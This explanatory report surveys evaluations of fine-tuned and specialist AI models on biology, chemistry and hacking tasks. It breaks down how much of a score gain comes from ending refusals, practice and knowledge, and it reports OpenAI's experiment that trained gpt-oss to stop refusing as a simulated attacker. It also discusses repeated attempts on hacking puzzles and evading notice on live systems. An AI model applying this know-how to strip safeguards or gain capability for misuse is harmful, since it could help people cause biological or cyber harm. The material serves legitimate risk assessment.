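Suppose the chemistry specialist's score rises from 40% to 60% on a version of the quiz where models write out their answers, so refusals count as mistakes. The testers also have two intermediate versions of the model. All numbers here are invented.

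| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Released model | 40% |
| Non-refusing version, no chemistry training | 45% |
| Non-refusing version after practice on unrelated multiple-choice questions | 49% |
| Chemistry specialist | 60% |

Fewer refusals account for five points of the gain, and practice with the format accounts for four. The other 11 points came with the chemistry training and could be from new knowledge or better recall of what the model already knew.

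To separate recall from new knowledge, the testers check which quiz answers appear in the specialist's training papers, and half do. The practiced version scored 49% on both halves. The specialist scores 65% on questions the papers cover and 55% on the rest. It can't have learned the uncovered answers from the papers, so the six-point gain there is probably recall. If recall also added six points on the covered half, the other ten points of that half's gain came from the papers, which is five points on the whole quiz.

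The full split is then:

- fewer refusals: 5 points
- practice with the format: 4 points
- recall: 6 points
- new knowledge: 5 points

Only about 20 of the 82 extra correct answers reflect something the model has newly learned.

This estimate is uncertain because each half has only 204 questions. If a quarter of the answers change between the practiced version and the specialist, whether from right to wrong or wrong to right, the ten-point difference between the halves has a margin of error of about nine points. New knowledge could then account for anything from almost nothing to nearly ten points on the whole quiz.

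Some of the six points for recall may also come from shortcuts that the model picked up from chemistry writing, which practice on unrelated questions wouldn't reveal. An answer-only test could give some idea of how many. The split might also be different if testers measured practice before dealing with refusals, because the benefit of practice wouldn't show up on questions the model refuses to answer.

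Even with these problems, the exercise is much more informative than a single before-and-after comparison. A specialist that gained 15 points from fewer refusals could have the same final score as one that gained 15 from new knowledge, but the first specialist's score would mostly be evidence about the original model.

### A parallel in genome models

Genome models learn from DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested Evo 2 with a set of evaluations called BioRiskEval. After fine-tuning, the correlation between its predictions of how mutations affect viruses and laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be a perfect match. Its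 predictions of virus severity hardly improved. The researchers found a similar correlation for mutations, 0.159, by examining the original model's internal activations, so much of the improvement on mutations may have come from knowledge the model already had.

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) compared a fine-tuned Evo 2 with a control version tuned on viruses that infect only bacteria. The fine-tuned model became much better at predicting the sequences it had trained on, but its lead over the control on unseen sequences was not statistically significant. It became slightly better at identifying mutations that help a virus escape the immune system, scoring 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.8 for a purpose-built tool. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and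 colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning protein models restored nearly all of the predictive performance lost by filtering their pretraining data.

These results fall far short of what designing a virus would require. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, consider a correlation of about 0.2 far too low for reliable misuse. Black and colleagues tested only Evo 2's predictions, not whether it could generate new sequences, and any sequence it generated would still have to work in a laboratory.

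## Fine-tuned models on laboratory protocols and troubleshooting

In the biology half of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment, Wallace and colleagues tried to improve both a model's knowledge of biology and its ability to troubleshoot experiments, and measured the two separately. This makes the experiment a useful check on whether a model that learns more biology also gets better at fixing experiments.

They started with gpt-oss-120b, which has roughly 120 billion parameters, and played the well-funded attacker described earlier. They used reinforcement learning, with the same software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, and let the model search the web during training. Besides tasks that taught it to browse and to stop refusing, the training material included:

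- public question sets, among them WMDP's own biology and chemistry questions, the biology part of GPQA (a graduate-level science quiz), one section of LAB-Bench, and BioLP-bench, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols
- OpenAI's private biology sets, including one on tacit knowledge made with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific
- protocols from the internet into which o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find

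Wallace and colleagues added the protocols with inserted errors because, in early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at debugging protocols. WMDP was in the training data, so we could have learned very little from the finished model's WMDP score.

This experiment gives only a loose upper limit on what a small specialized model could do. A 7-billion-parameter model has about a seventeenth as many parameters as the model tested here, so it would probably do worse on the same tests if the two starting models were equally recent. But a newer small model might start from a higher level. Someone could also train it only on protocols instead of OpenAI's broad mixture.

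### Four tests and their human baselines

ProtocolQA is the section of LAB-Bench that Epoch AI criticized for its planted errors. Each question gives a published protocol with a serious mistake added, describes the result of following it, and asks how to fix the procedure. The original version is multiple-choice. OpenAI removed the options from 108 questions so that models had to write short answers, which GPT-4o graded. OpenAI also blocked websites where a model could have looked up the correct protocol. Nineteen scientists with PhDs took the test, and OpenAI set the baseline at 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

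OpenAI made TroubleshootingBench for this study. Biologists with PhDs wrote out protocols that they had used themselves and that weren't available online. For each protocol, they wrote three questions about an experiment that goes wrong because someone performs a step badly, such as breaking up a tissue sample in the wrong way. OpenAI kept 52 of more than 100 protocols. Twelve other experts answered one question per protocol, and the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. Even good biologists seem to find it hard to diagnose a problem in someone else's procedure from a written description.

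The tacit-knowledge test is a multiple-choice quiz, also made with Gryphon Scientific. Its answers are supposed to be obscure to people outside the field, and finding one might mean tracking down a paper's authors. The 80% baseline is the score a group of experts gets when their most common answer to each question is used. The last test has long-form questions about creating a biological threat. A language model grades the answers against detailed marking schemes, and human experts score about 20%.

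These baselines aren't equally demanding. The 80% baseline for the tacit-knowledge test is a high bar because it comes from a group's most common answers, which are usually better than a typical member's. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63% on the same test.

### Better answers, but weak troubleshooting

| Test | Answer format | Human baseline | gpt-oss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
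| Long-form threat questions | Written | About 20% | Above the baseline (0% as released) |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple choice | 80% (group), 63% (80th percentile) | Between the two baselines |
| ProtocolQA | Short written answer | 54% (80th percentile), 42% (median) | Below both baselines |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short written answer | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the baseline |

Compared with a strong individual expert, gpt-oss did well on the tacit-knowledge quiz and badly on both troubleshooting tests. On ProtocolQA it scored below the median expert. Lack of practice is a poor explanation for this, since the model had trained on protocols with planted errors similar to those in ProtocolQA. Answer format doesn't explain it either, because the model beat the experts on the long-form questions, which had no options to choose from.

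Familiarity with the questions could explain some of the model's good results. Gryphon Scientific helped to make both of the tests on which the model did well and one of the training sets, so the model may have learned what the firm's question writers tend to ask about. Marking schemes for long answers also reward covering many points, which suits a model that can search the web and write at length. However, the training also included data made specifically for troubleshooting, and the model still did worse than the experts at that.

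METR (2025) reviewed the experiment for OpenAI and made 17 recommendations. Several were about ProtocolQA, because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. OpenAI would have learned little from a model passing the other three. The experiment's conclusions therefore depended heavily on one test of 108 questions, all based on public protocols, so it was sensible to add an uncontaminated test of the same skill.

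Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to ending refusals and to browsing. The effect of ending refusals is clearest on the long-form questions, where the score started at zero. Neither source of improvement is evidence that the model learned much biology during fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and scored lower on the other three tests. Compared with other open-weight models, it was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and the differences on the long-form questions were too small to distinguish from noise. It had a statistically significant lead over the other open-weight models on TroubleshootingBench, but the biology training can't explain that lead because gpt-oss also had one before the training.

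OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of text in several biology datasets when it first trained gpt-oss. To see whether this had weakened the model, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction, after training both in the same way to stop refusing requests. The two scored similarly on biology tests. The researchers suggest that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But they also say that restoring the hazardous documents they had filtered out could still help, since many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. They didn't test this, so it remains unclear how much a specialized model could gain from more training on the right material.

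### Why voting didn't help

An attacker could also run the model many times on the same question and take the most common answer. Wallace and colleagues tried this on the tacit-knowledge quiz and found that adding more runs did not improve the score.

Taking a majority vote over several runs helps when a model is usually right and its mistakes are scattered, but it hurts when the model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering one question correctly and a 30% chance on another, and whenever it gets a question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer. A majority vote over five independent runs changes those chances to about 68% and 16%, which lowers the model's average score from 45% to 42%.

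If the tacit-knowledge quiz contains a mixture like this, the gains and losses could roughly cancel. A model that lacks knowledge won't acquire it by answering again. We can't tell from this result whether voting, or having the model review its own answers, would help with troubleshooting, where the model might catch something on a second look at a protocol that it missed on the first.

### Tests from outside OpenAI

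SecureBio also evaluated the fine-tuned gpt-oss, using four tests:

- the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on the knowledge needed to work with selected pathogens
- the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with 200 questions on common laboratory methods
- 101 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that don't need an image, because gpt-oss can't read images
- World-Class Biology, with 70 written-answer questions that only a few experts could answer

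On average across the four SecureBio tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. On OpenAI's own tests, o3 was usually ahead. The difference may come from the mix of questions, since three of the four SecureBio tests offer answer options. Wallace and colleagues didn't have SecureBio results for Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after the analysis was finished, so these tests don't show whether gpt-oss was ahead of the best open-weight models of the time.

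Omitting the images matters because someone who wants help with a failed experiment may have a photograph of a gel or a culture dish, and a text-only model depends on the user to describe it correctly. A score on questions that need no image is weak evidence of how well the model would help in those situations.

General-purpose models have also improved since o3. On the full 322-question virology test, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a later, unreleased model, which was higher than any leading model it had tested before and in the 100th percentile compared with human experts. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, describes models outperforming experts on several biology tests within two years, and says that the team behind the research confirmed AI-written protocols in a real laboratory. So a specialist built on a stronger model than gpt-oss, which dates from 2025, might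 not share the weakness that OpenAI found in it.

### How far the experiment can be stretched

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they might have underestimated what fine-tuning can do. Their training sets were fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills. The model had simple tools, and they did not try combining it with other models or specialist software. They also note that most of their tests are harmless stand-ins for particular difficult steps, so a gain on one is only indirect evidence about the whole task.

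Other problems affect the comparison between models. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 or Qwen3 Thinking, and didn't give those models the same tools, which probably made gpt-oss look better relative to them than it was. Some scores also have margins of error several points wide. The margin must be especially wide on TroubleshootingBench because it has only 52 questions, so sampling error alone gives a score near the expert threshold a margin of about 13 points either way.

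The researchers add that evaluation scores don't measure how easy a model is to fine-tune or how often it makes things up. Both matter especially for small specialized models. A small model that anyone can retrain on one machine might attract more users than a better model that needs a cluster, and a beginner might not notice when the small model invents a step.

### Small biomedical models and large generalists

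Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *BioProBench*, tested three smaller models tuned on biomedical text: BioMedGPT-10B, BioMistral-7B and its variant BioMistral-7B-DARE. They turned nearly 27,000 human-written protocols into more than 550,000 exercises and kept some back as a test. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions about details of a protocol, put shuffled steps in order, judge whether a step contained an error, and write a protocol.

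| Model | Multiple-choice questions | Steps in exactly the right order | Judging whether a step is wrong | Expected steps included when writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3% | 51.8% | 64.8% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.8% | 46.0% | 62.9% | 34.9% |
| BioMedGPT-10B | 20–21% | 2.0% | 51.5% | 19.4% |
| BioMistral-7B | 20–21% | 4.2% | 49.8% | 3.4% |

The specialists did badly at everything, including the quiz. If the quiz questions have five options, as a published example does, the specialists scored about what guessing would give.

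Many of these failures had little to do with biology. BioMedGPT and BioMistral gave unusable replies to more than 90% of the ordering exercises, and the specialist models gave no usable answer to between a third and a half of the quiz questions. If the ordering scores count unusable replies as wrong, BioMistral got about half of its usable orderings right, close to Gemini's rate. Those may have been the easiest exercises, but BioMistral's 4.2% score doesn't measure how well it understands procedures, even though an unusable reply is no help to a user whatever the cause.

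The task of judging whether a step is wrong gives a fairer comparison, because almost every reply was usable. The specialist models were right about half the time, which is what guessing would achieve. The general models did only somewhat better, at 56% to 65%.

The choice of measure matters a lot here. BioMistral-7B-DARE has an F1 score of 62.4% on this task, close to DeepSeek-R1's 64.0%, the best among the generalists. F1 combines precision (how many of the steps a model flags are really wrong) and recall (how many of the wrong steps it flags):

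- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BioMistral-7B-DARE had a recall of 83% but a precision of only 50%, because it flagged most steps whether or not they were wrong. If half the steps are wrong, a program that flags every step has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 67%, which is higher than any generalist's score in the direct version of the test. A user who relied on such a model would change steps that were already correct.

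A model can judge a protocol step correctly for the wrong reason, and a user trying to repair an experiment needs the right reason too. In a version of the test that asked models to explain their answers, DeepSeek-R1 was right about 63% of the steps, but its reasoning matched the real flaw only 45% of the time. Gemini's figures were 69% and 39%. DeepSeek-V3 graded the reasoning and may have favored DeepSeek-R1, which comes from the same developer.

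In the writing task, BioMedGPT used about as many of the expected technical terms as the generalists did, with a keyword score of 19.7% compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-R1. But it included only 19.4% of the expected steps, while DeepSeek-R1 included 34.9%. A beginner might find the missing steps hard to notice because BioMedGPT's protocols had the right vocabulary.

Liu, Lv and colleagues suggest that the specialists were too small and that general biomedical text had not prepared them for protocols. Their comparison can't separate these explanations, because the specialists were much smaller than most of the generalists and the study doesn't compare the specialists with the models they were fine-tuned from. Fine-tuning might have improved them a little, made them worse at following instructions, or both.

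### Two ways to train the same small model

Two other studies allow a comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning. Both started with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight, general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters. One trained it mainly on quiz questions and the other on protocols.

In *BioAlchemy*, Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train BioAlchemist-8B on about 150,000 biology questions, mostly multiple-choice, that a language model had written from research papers. They compared it with several other models, including the general-purpose gpt-oss-20b.

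| Test | Qwen3-8B | BioAlchemist-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA biology quiz | 42.6% | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| PubMedQA (questions on medical papers) | 69.0% | 68.3% | 72.8% |
| ProtocolQA, multiple-choice | 42.7% | 46.2% | 52.8% |
| Working with DNA and protein sequences | 8.4% | 22.3% | 18.1% |
| Cloning scenarios | 5.8% | 15.2% | 7.3% |

OpenAI's experiment seems to fit this pattern. The specialist model gained almost 20 points on a hard biology quiz but less than four on protocols. It also overtook gpt-oss-20b on the quiz while staying well behind it on ProtocolQA, so ranking the two by quiz score would have put the worse troubleshooter first.

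The contrast is less clear given the number of questions on each quiz. The reported scores are consistent with a GPQA biology quiz of only 19 questions, so the 20-point gain is fewer than four extra right answers. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, and the specialist's gain there is also about four answers. Hsu and colleagues averaged ten runs, which reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers, but a different set of 19 questions could still easily give a much larger or smaller gain.

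Their other experiments give some support to the contrast. They trained five versions of the same model on four datasets, using one dataset in two ways. The versions scored from 37% to 58% on the GPQA questions but stayed between 43% and 46% on ProtocolQA. Changing the quiz material seems to have had little effect on troubleshooting, at least for a model of this size.

The specialist model did improve at some practical skills. Its gain on the sequence test is the most reliable of the five, because that test appears to have 600 questions, so 14 points is about 83 more right answers. Some of the gain may come from giving more usable answers, since the original model scored 8.4%, lower than we would expect from guessing. But the training questions came from research papers on genetics and microbiology, so a real improvement at working with sequences would not be surprising.

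*Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Thoth, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on protocols instead. Training started with a large collection of protocols, moved on to worked examples of tasks such as planning, scaling and troubleshooting, and ended with reinforcement learning on protocol writing. Thoth averaged 52.1% on a test of protocol writing, compared with 34.3% for the original model and 48.4% for GPT-4o.

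Thoth's average score on three outside tests of general science, including LAB-Bench and PubMedQA, rose by almost 11 points as well. In this case, practical skill and quiz scores rose together in a small, specialized model that anyone could run.

Training on questions and answers alone had no such effect. Sun and colleagues trained one version only on basic questions about protocols and another only on question-and-answer examples of protocol writing. Both scored about 30% on the four measures of wording, compared with 31% for the original model and 49% for Thoth. Together with the BioAlchemy result, this suggests that training on protocols can improve a model's quiz answers more readily than training on quiz answers improves its protocols. If so, two specialist models with the same quiz score could differ a lot in practical ability, depending on their training data.

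### Matching a protocol on paper

It's less clear that Thoth's protocols would be more useful in a laboratory. Sun and colleagues scored each one by comparing it with a reference protocol, and they built the test in much the same way as the training data. Some of the measures also resemble the reward that Thoth received in training. Part of that reward depends on the number of steps:

- step score = cos(πd / 2M) if d is less than M, and 0 otherwise

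Here d is the difference in step count between the model's protocol and the reference, and M is 60% of the reference's step count, rounded down. If the reference has ten steps, a protocol with 12 steps gets 0.87 and one with 16 gets zero. The training procedure multiplies this step score by the score for content, so a correct protocol that splits the work into 16 small steps scores zero overall.

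This part of the reward encourages a model to match the style of the reference protocols. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the trained model's average score on the test fell to 35.3%, almost back to the level of the original Qwen3-8B. But its score for using the right actions, materials and conditions fell only from 46.6% to 43.7%. The model lost points mainly for dividing the procedure up differently.

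GPT-5's average score of 32.8% on this test, lower than that of the untuned 8-billion-parameter model, is another reason for caution. Sun and colleagues say that reasoning models often write protocols too complicated for laboratory use, and they may well be right. But a test that ranks GPT-5 below a small untuned model is probably measuring conciseness and conformity as well as knowledge of biology. Thoth did improve on these measures, but we can't tell from them how many more experiments would succeed.

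The evidence from chemistry is even further from laboratory work. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *ChemOrch* that fine-tuning on computer-generated exercises improved models' answers to chemistry questions and their use of chemistry software. The exercises include predicting a molecule's properties and translating between chemical names. These abilities are useful, but a chemist with the right software already has them. The improvements also don't show whether a model could work out why a procedure had failed.

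### Problems that nobody has pointed out

Most of these tests indicate where the model should look, or at least that something has gone wrong. *LabCompiler* (2026) describes a harder task in which a model must find and repair the faults in a protocol, with no suggested corrections and without damaging the correct parts. Some protocols contain planted faults, such as a missing step or a sample count that changes halfway through. Others contain mistakes that student teams made in a synthetic biology competition and that experts later identified.

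A test like this would catch a model that flags everything, because unnecessary changes count against it. Using student mistakes also avoids Epoch AI's objection to planted errors.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) bases its 149 tasks on changes that working scientists made to published protocols for their own experiments. The tasks cover nine areas of laboratory biology and are worded as a scientist might ask a language model. Scientists with PhDs and at least three years of laboratory experience reviewed the tasks and marking schemes. An answer earns credit for dealing with how a change affects later steps in the procedure, so a model can't do well just by naming the right substitute. This would be a good test for a specialist like Thoth, which was rewarded in training for reproducing a reference protocol, because these tasks require adapting one.

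## Fine-tuned models on multi-step tasks done with tools

In an agentic task, the model writes a command, software runs it and returns the output, and the model decides what to do next. This repeats until the model submits a result or runs out of time.

Suppose we give a model 30 files of weather records and ask for a town's average yearly rainfall. The model has to plan the work and call the right program with the right file names. One file might be in inches while the others are in millimetres, and this won't trigger an error message. If a command hangs, the model should stop it instead of waiting for an hour. If the program crashes, the model should fix the problem rather than guess a plausible number. Hardly any of this requires knowledge of weather, but small chances of error at each step add up over a long task.

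A multiple-choice quiz tests almost none of the skills a model needs to complete multi-step tasks with tools. A fine-tuned model could gain 20 points on WMDP and be no better at finishing a task. But if it was already a competent agent that lacked only the knowledge, the same gain could make it better at the task.

### Training on hacking puzzles

In the cybersecurity half of the gpt-oss experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 puzzles from public hacking competitions rather than on facts about security. In these puzzles, contestants break into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden string of text. The model worked in a terminal with standard security-testing software. It could also browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions.

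They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test and added five simulated computer networks, where a model has to explore a larger system and chain many steps together. They had no human baseline, but expected a security professional could solve all five networks and most of the puzzles.

The training raised the model's score on professional puzzles slightly, within the margin of error, and it still scored below OpenAI's o3. On the simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it had hints.

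In biology, most of the improvement came from ending refusals and from browsing, but neither helped much with the cybersecurity tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused them. The trained model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

Most of the model's failures had little to do with cybersecurity. It wasted time on slow commands, misunderstood time limits, made mistakes in its tool calls, neglected hints, gave up on promising approaches too early, and sometimes guessed the answer. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that the puzzles made so little difference, since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in general agentic skills before its release.

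The study may still have underestimated what training could do. Its puzzles covered cryptography well but included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Earlier studies had also found that agents do better with software that helps them track their progress and delegate parts of a task.

Wallace and colleagues also tried training the model on a stronger model's successful attempts, and having it propose several next commands and pick the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points. Repeating whole puzzles works better in principle. If a model has a chance p of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, then

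- P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. With that many attempts, a model that solves a puzzle only 1% of the time would have about a 97% chance of solving it at least once.

Someone searching public code for flaws on their own machine may be able to make hundreds of attempts, but that many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention. Retrying also requires knowing when an attempt has worked. This is easy when the goal is to find a hidden string, but finding out whether a single laboratory attempt had worked could take weeks.

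### Newer models on simulated networks

The 0% result dates from 2025, and leading models have improved a lot since then. By December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had reported that leading general-purpose models could complete its hardest simulated network.

The institute's result isn't direct evidence about small specialized models. The open-weight models described so far did much worse. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored zero on OpenAI's test networks, and none of the four models in Meta's tests fully broke into a practice machine.

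None of these results show how a current 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on hacking would do. If gpt-oss failed mostly because it was a poor agent, a fine-tuned model's chances depend heavily on how good an agent its starting model is. To find out, testers would need to repeat the network tests with a current small model, before and after fine-tuning.

### Choosing and running biological software

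In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND (2026) tested two separate abilities, knowing which program to use and being able to run it, in seven leading general-purpose models, three of them open-weight. They began with 61 questions about choosing software, of which 32 described a general function, such as generating protein structures, and 29 described a specific biological goal. The models could search the web and answered each question twice, once by choosing from 53 programs and once by naming a program themselves.

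On the general questions, six of the seven models scored above 80% when they had a list, and many scored close to 80% without one. On the questions set in a scenario, many scores were between about 30% and 70%.

This looks like a gap between knowing a tool and knowing when to use it, but there are other explanations. The scenarios involved some biological risk, so the closed models often refused or ran into a content filter. Refusals can't explain the whole drop, because scores also fell for models that answered nearly every question. The scenario questions may also have been harder, since Lee and colleagues wrote the two sets of questions separately. A cleaner test would have models write the same program with and without the scenario.

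The models then had to run two biology programs from source code. In a harmless version of one task, they used a design program to alter green fluorescent protein, which biologists use as a glowing marker. Lee and colleagues scored whether a model used the program properly and whether its proteins met basic requirements, such as the right length. They did not check whether any of the proteins would work.

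The models that agreed to do the tasks often succeeded, but most failed at least once in ten attempts. Many failures came from a single data-handling mistake. Grok 4.3 often abandoned the design program after finding that its computer had no graphics processor, even though, according to its instructions, it didn't need one. Lee and colleagues think that a user who asked questions and checked the work could have prevented many of these failures, even without knowing the software.

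They also tried adding more biological information to the instructions. This helped with the fluorescent protein, partly because one of the added facts was the required length, which models had been getting wrong. It didn't help consistently on the other tasks. In one case the models did noticeably worse as the instructions became more detailed, although refusals by the strongest models make that result harder to interpret. The extra facts seem to have helped when they happened to address the mistake a model was making.

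None of the seven models was small or tuned for biology, but Lee and colleagues mention an OpenAI test of a fine-tuned GPT-4o. It succeeded in only 10% of its attempts at a task with AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. The other models in that test, including OpenAI's o1, scored 0%, so fine-tuning may have helped.

### Following a protocol and working without one

Little public data exists on small models doing hazardous tasks, so harmless research tasks have to serve as a proxy. Analyzing brain scans is a useful proxy because it requires running specialized software in long sequences, and a mistake can go unnoticed.

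*NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 56 multi-step tasks to do with tools. Each model did every task twice, once with a protocol that listed the programs, steps and settings, and once with the same data and goal but having to work out the procedure itself. A score of 1 means the model got everything right.

| Models | Scores with the protocol | Scores without it | Average drop |
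|---|---|---|---|
| 11 closed models | 0.935–0.994 | 0.810–0.949 | 0.09 |
| 8 open-weight models | 0.497–0.845 | 0.125–0.658 | 0.38 |

Some of the open-weight models could follow a procedure fairly well but had much more trouble working one out themselves. The difference was greatest on tasks with several processing steps. Without the protocol, the three best open-weight models' scores fell by an average of 0.61 on those tasks, compared with 0.14 on tasks that needed only one operation.

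Part of the drop might come from the scoring. Zhong and colleagues compared each result with a fixed reference, so a model could lose marks for a reasonable analysis that differed from theirs, which is more likely when it has to choose the steps itself. They reduced this problem by telling models to use standard settings wherever the goal left a choice open. The closed models also lost very little under the same scoring, which suggests that the tasks were fair enough without the protocol.

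The gap between closed and open-weight models may be mostly due to size. The open-weight models ran on local machines, and the largest had 122 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the biggest open-weight models. The results are more relevant to the small models that people usually fine-tune. Zhong and colleagues ran each model only once per condition, so small differences between individual models mean little, but an average drop of 0.38 is unlikely to be due to chance.

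A user who already has a good protocol could therefore get useful work out of a model that would fail if it had to plan the work itself. Evaluators who test a fine-tuned model only with a protocol supplied will overestimate what it can do for a user who doesn't have one.

Twelve of the tasks also contained faulty data, such as corrupted images, and the models had to report the problem rather than invent a result. These tasks are a good test of whether an agent notices errors, because the software doesn't always fail on bad input.

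### A research specialist that lost to a generalist

A specialist model trained to use tools can still do badly on a new task. DR Tulu, a small open model from Ai2, was trained to search for sources and write research reports. It had performed about as well as OpenAI's deep research system on existing tests.

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tested models on questions from 268 medical reviews by Cochrane, a respected organization that summarizes medical evidence. A model had to find the relevant studies and write a paragraph stating what they showed. The paragraph earned points for statements that the review supported and for covering the review's own conclusions, and lost points for contradictions. Jung and colleagues blocked access to the reviews so that models couldn't copy the answer.

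DR Tulu scored 0.145. Qwen3.5-9B, a small general-purpose model, scored 0.248 under the same conditions. The best system in the main comparison, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337. A newer general-purpose model, GPT-6.1 Sol, later scored 0.411 on a different set of reviews.

Jung and colleagues suspect that DR Tulu had adapted too closely to the tests used in its training. It relied almost entirely on searching for excerpts from papers and opened a web page only about once every 50 questions. Qwen used about 29% of its tool calls to open web pages, which gave it more access to full texts. DR Tulu also had trouble following formatting instructions, so Jung and colleagues had to extract its conclusions from longer reports.

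The comparison isn't entirely fair. Qwen is a newer model, and its developer hasn't said when its training data end, so it may have seen some of the reviews during training. It scored 0.228 without tools, so searching added only 0.02.

When Jung and colleagues let the models look at the reviews, Qwen's score rose to 0.389 and DR Tulu's only to 0.175, which makes it less likely that prior knowledge explains the whole gap. DR Tulu seems to have been bad at finding or using the answer even when it was available. This is a serious weakness because a real user would have the unrestricted web, although a web search is less useful when nobody has published the answer.

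Fine-tuning isn't necessarily to blame. Jung and colleagues didn't test the model that DR Tulu was fine-tuned from, which might have done even worse.

### Choosing the next experiment

Even the strongest general-purpose models can have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it when making a decision. The company Gamow Labs built a test called LabBench (unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench questions) from 20 decisions in real laboratory records. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five leading agents the information a laboratory had at the time and asked what it should do next. They marked each answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

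OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents were much better at understanding past experiments than at choosing new ones. On average, they met 47% of the criteria about identifying what something was, but only 21% of those about choosing, committing to or ranking an option. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment to run first.

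To test whether the agents' errors came from a lack of knowledge, Reilly and colleagues selected five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task. The sentence pointed GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, without giving the answer. Astra then got all five right. In one task, four of the five agents had designed the right experiment but ranked it second. When Astra was given a hint to prioritize the experiment that could separate a cause from a side effect, its score on the task rose from 20% to 75%.

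This is fairly good evidence that the models knew enough to make these decisions, but the people who wrote the hints knew the answers. A user who could supply the right hint might not need much help with the decision. Each agent also attempted each task only once, so Astra might have got one or two of the five right on a second try without a hint. A laboratory's actual choice isn't always the only sensible one. Gamow Labs sells data of this kind, so it has an incentive to find a weakness that such data could fix.

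NIBench includes a test with a similar result. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra analyzed data from Alzheimer's patients and healthy volunteers to judge whether 36 scientific claims were supported. Their code reproduced their reported numbers in all 18 runs, but each model agreed with the experts' conclusion only 73% of the time. Claude's conclusions were more often too certain, and GPT-6 Astra's were more often too cautious. Checking that an agent's calculations run correctly would not have caught either kind of mistake.

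A specialist trained on more papers would not necessarily make these decisions better. It might learn an important fact that the generalists lacked, but the agents in LabBench often failed to act on facts already available to them.

### Small models trained to use tools

There is also good evidence that fine-tuning a small model on tool use can make it much better at using tools. In *CheMatAgent*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 137 programs for chemistry and materials science, mostly for routine calculations and looking up information. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of which program to call and what to enter. The hardest test questions needed several calls in a row.

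| Model | Choosing tools (F1) | Filling in their inputs (F1) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.8% | 41.2% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 92.7% | 83.5% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0% | 74.1% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.5% | 76.8% | 57% |

After fine-tuning, a model that had failed most of the questions did about as well as two commercial general-purpose models of the time. It was better than both at choosing tools and filling in their inputs, so an evaluation of the tool calls alone would have ranked it first, but it was no better at reaching a correct final answer.

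Wu and colleagues improved the same small model's results with a search procedure that tried different sequences of calls and kept the promising ones. Their system used separately trained models for planning, entering inputs and judging progress, and it answered 72% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o-mini reached 62% with the same kind of search but without the extra training. A small fine-tuned model can therefore outperform a larger general-purpose one on a narrow set of tasks, although both commercial models in this comparison are now well out of date.

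Some of the skill carried over to unfamiliar tools. Wu and colleagues tested the chemistry-trained model on materials science programs that weren't in its training data, again with questions that needed several calls. Its F1 score for choosing tools was 75%, compared with 30% for the original model and its own 93% on familiar tools. They didn't report final answers for this test, so we don't know how many more problems it solved. The two sets of questions came from the same automated process, which probably made the transfer easier.

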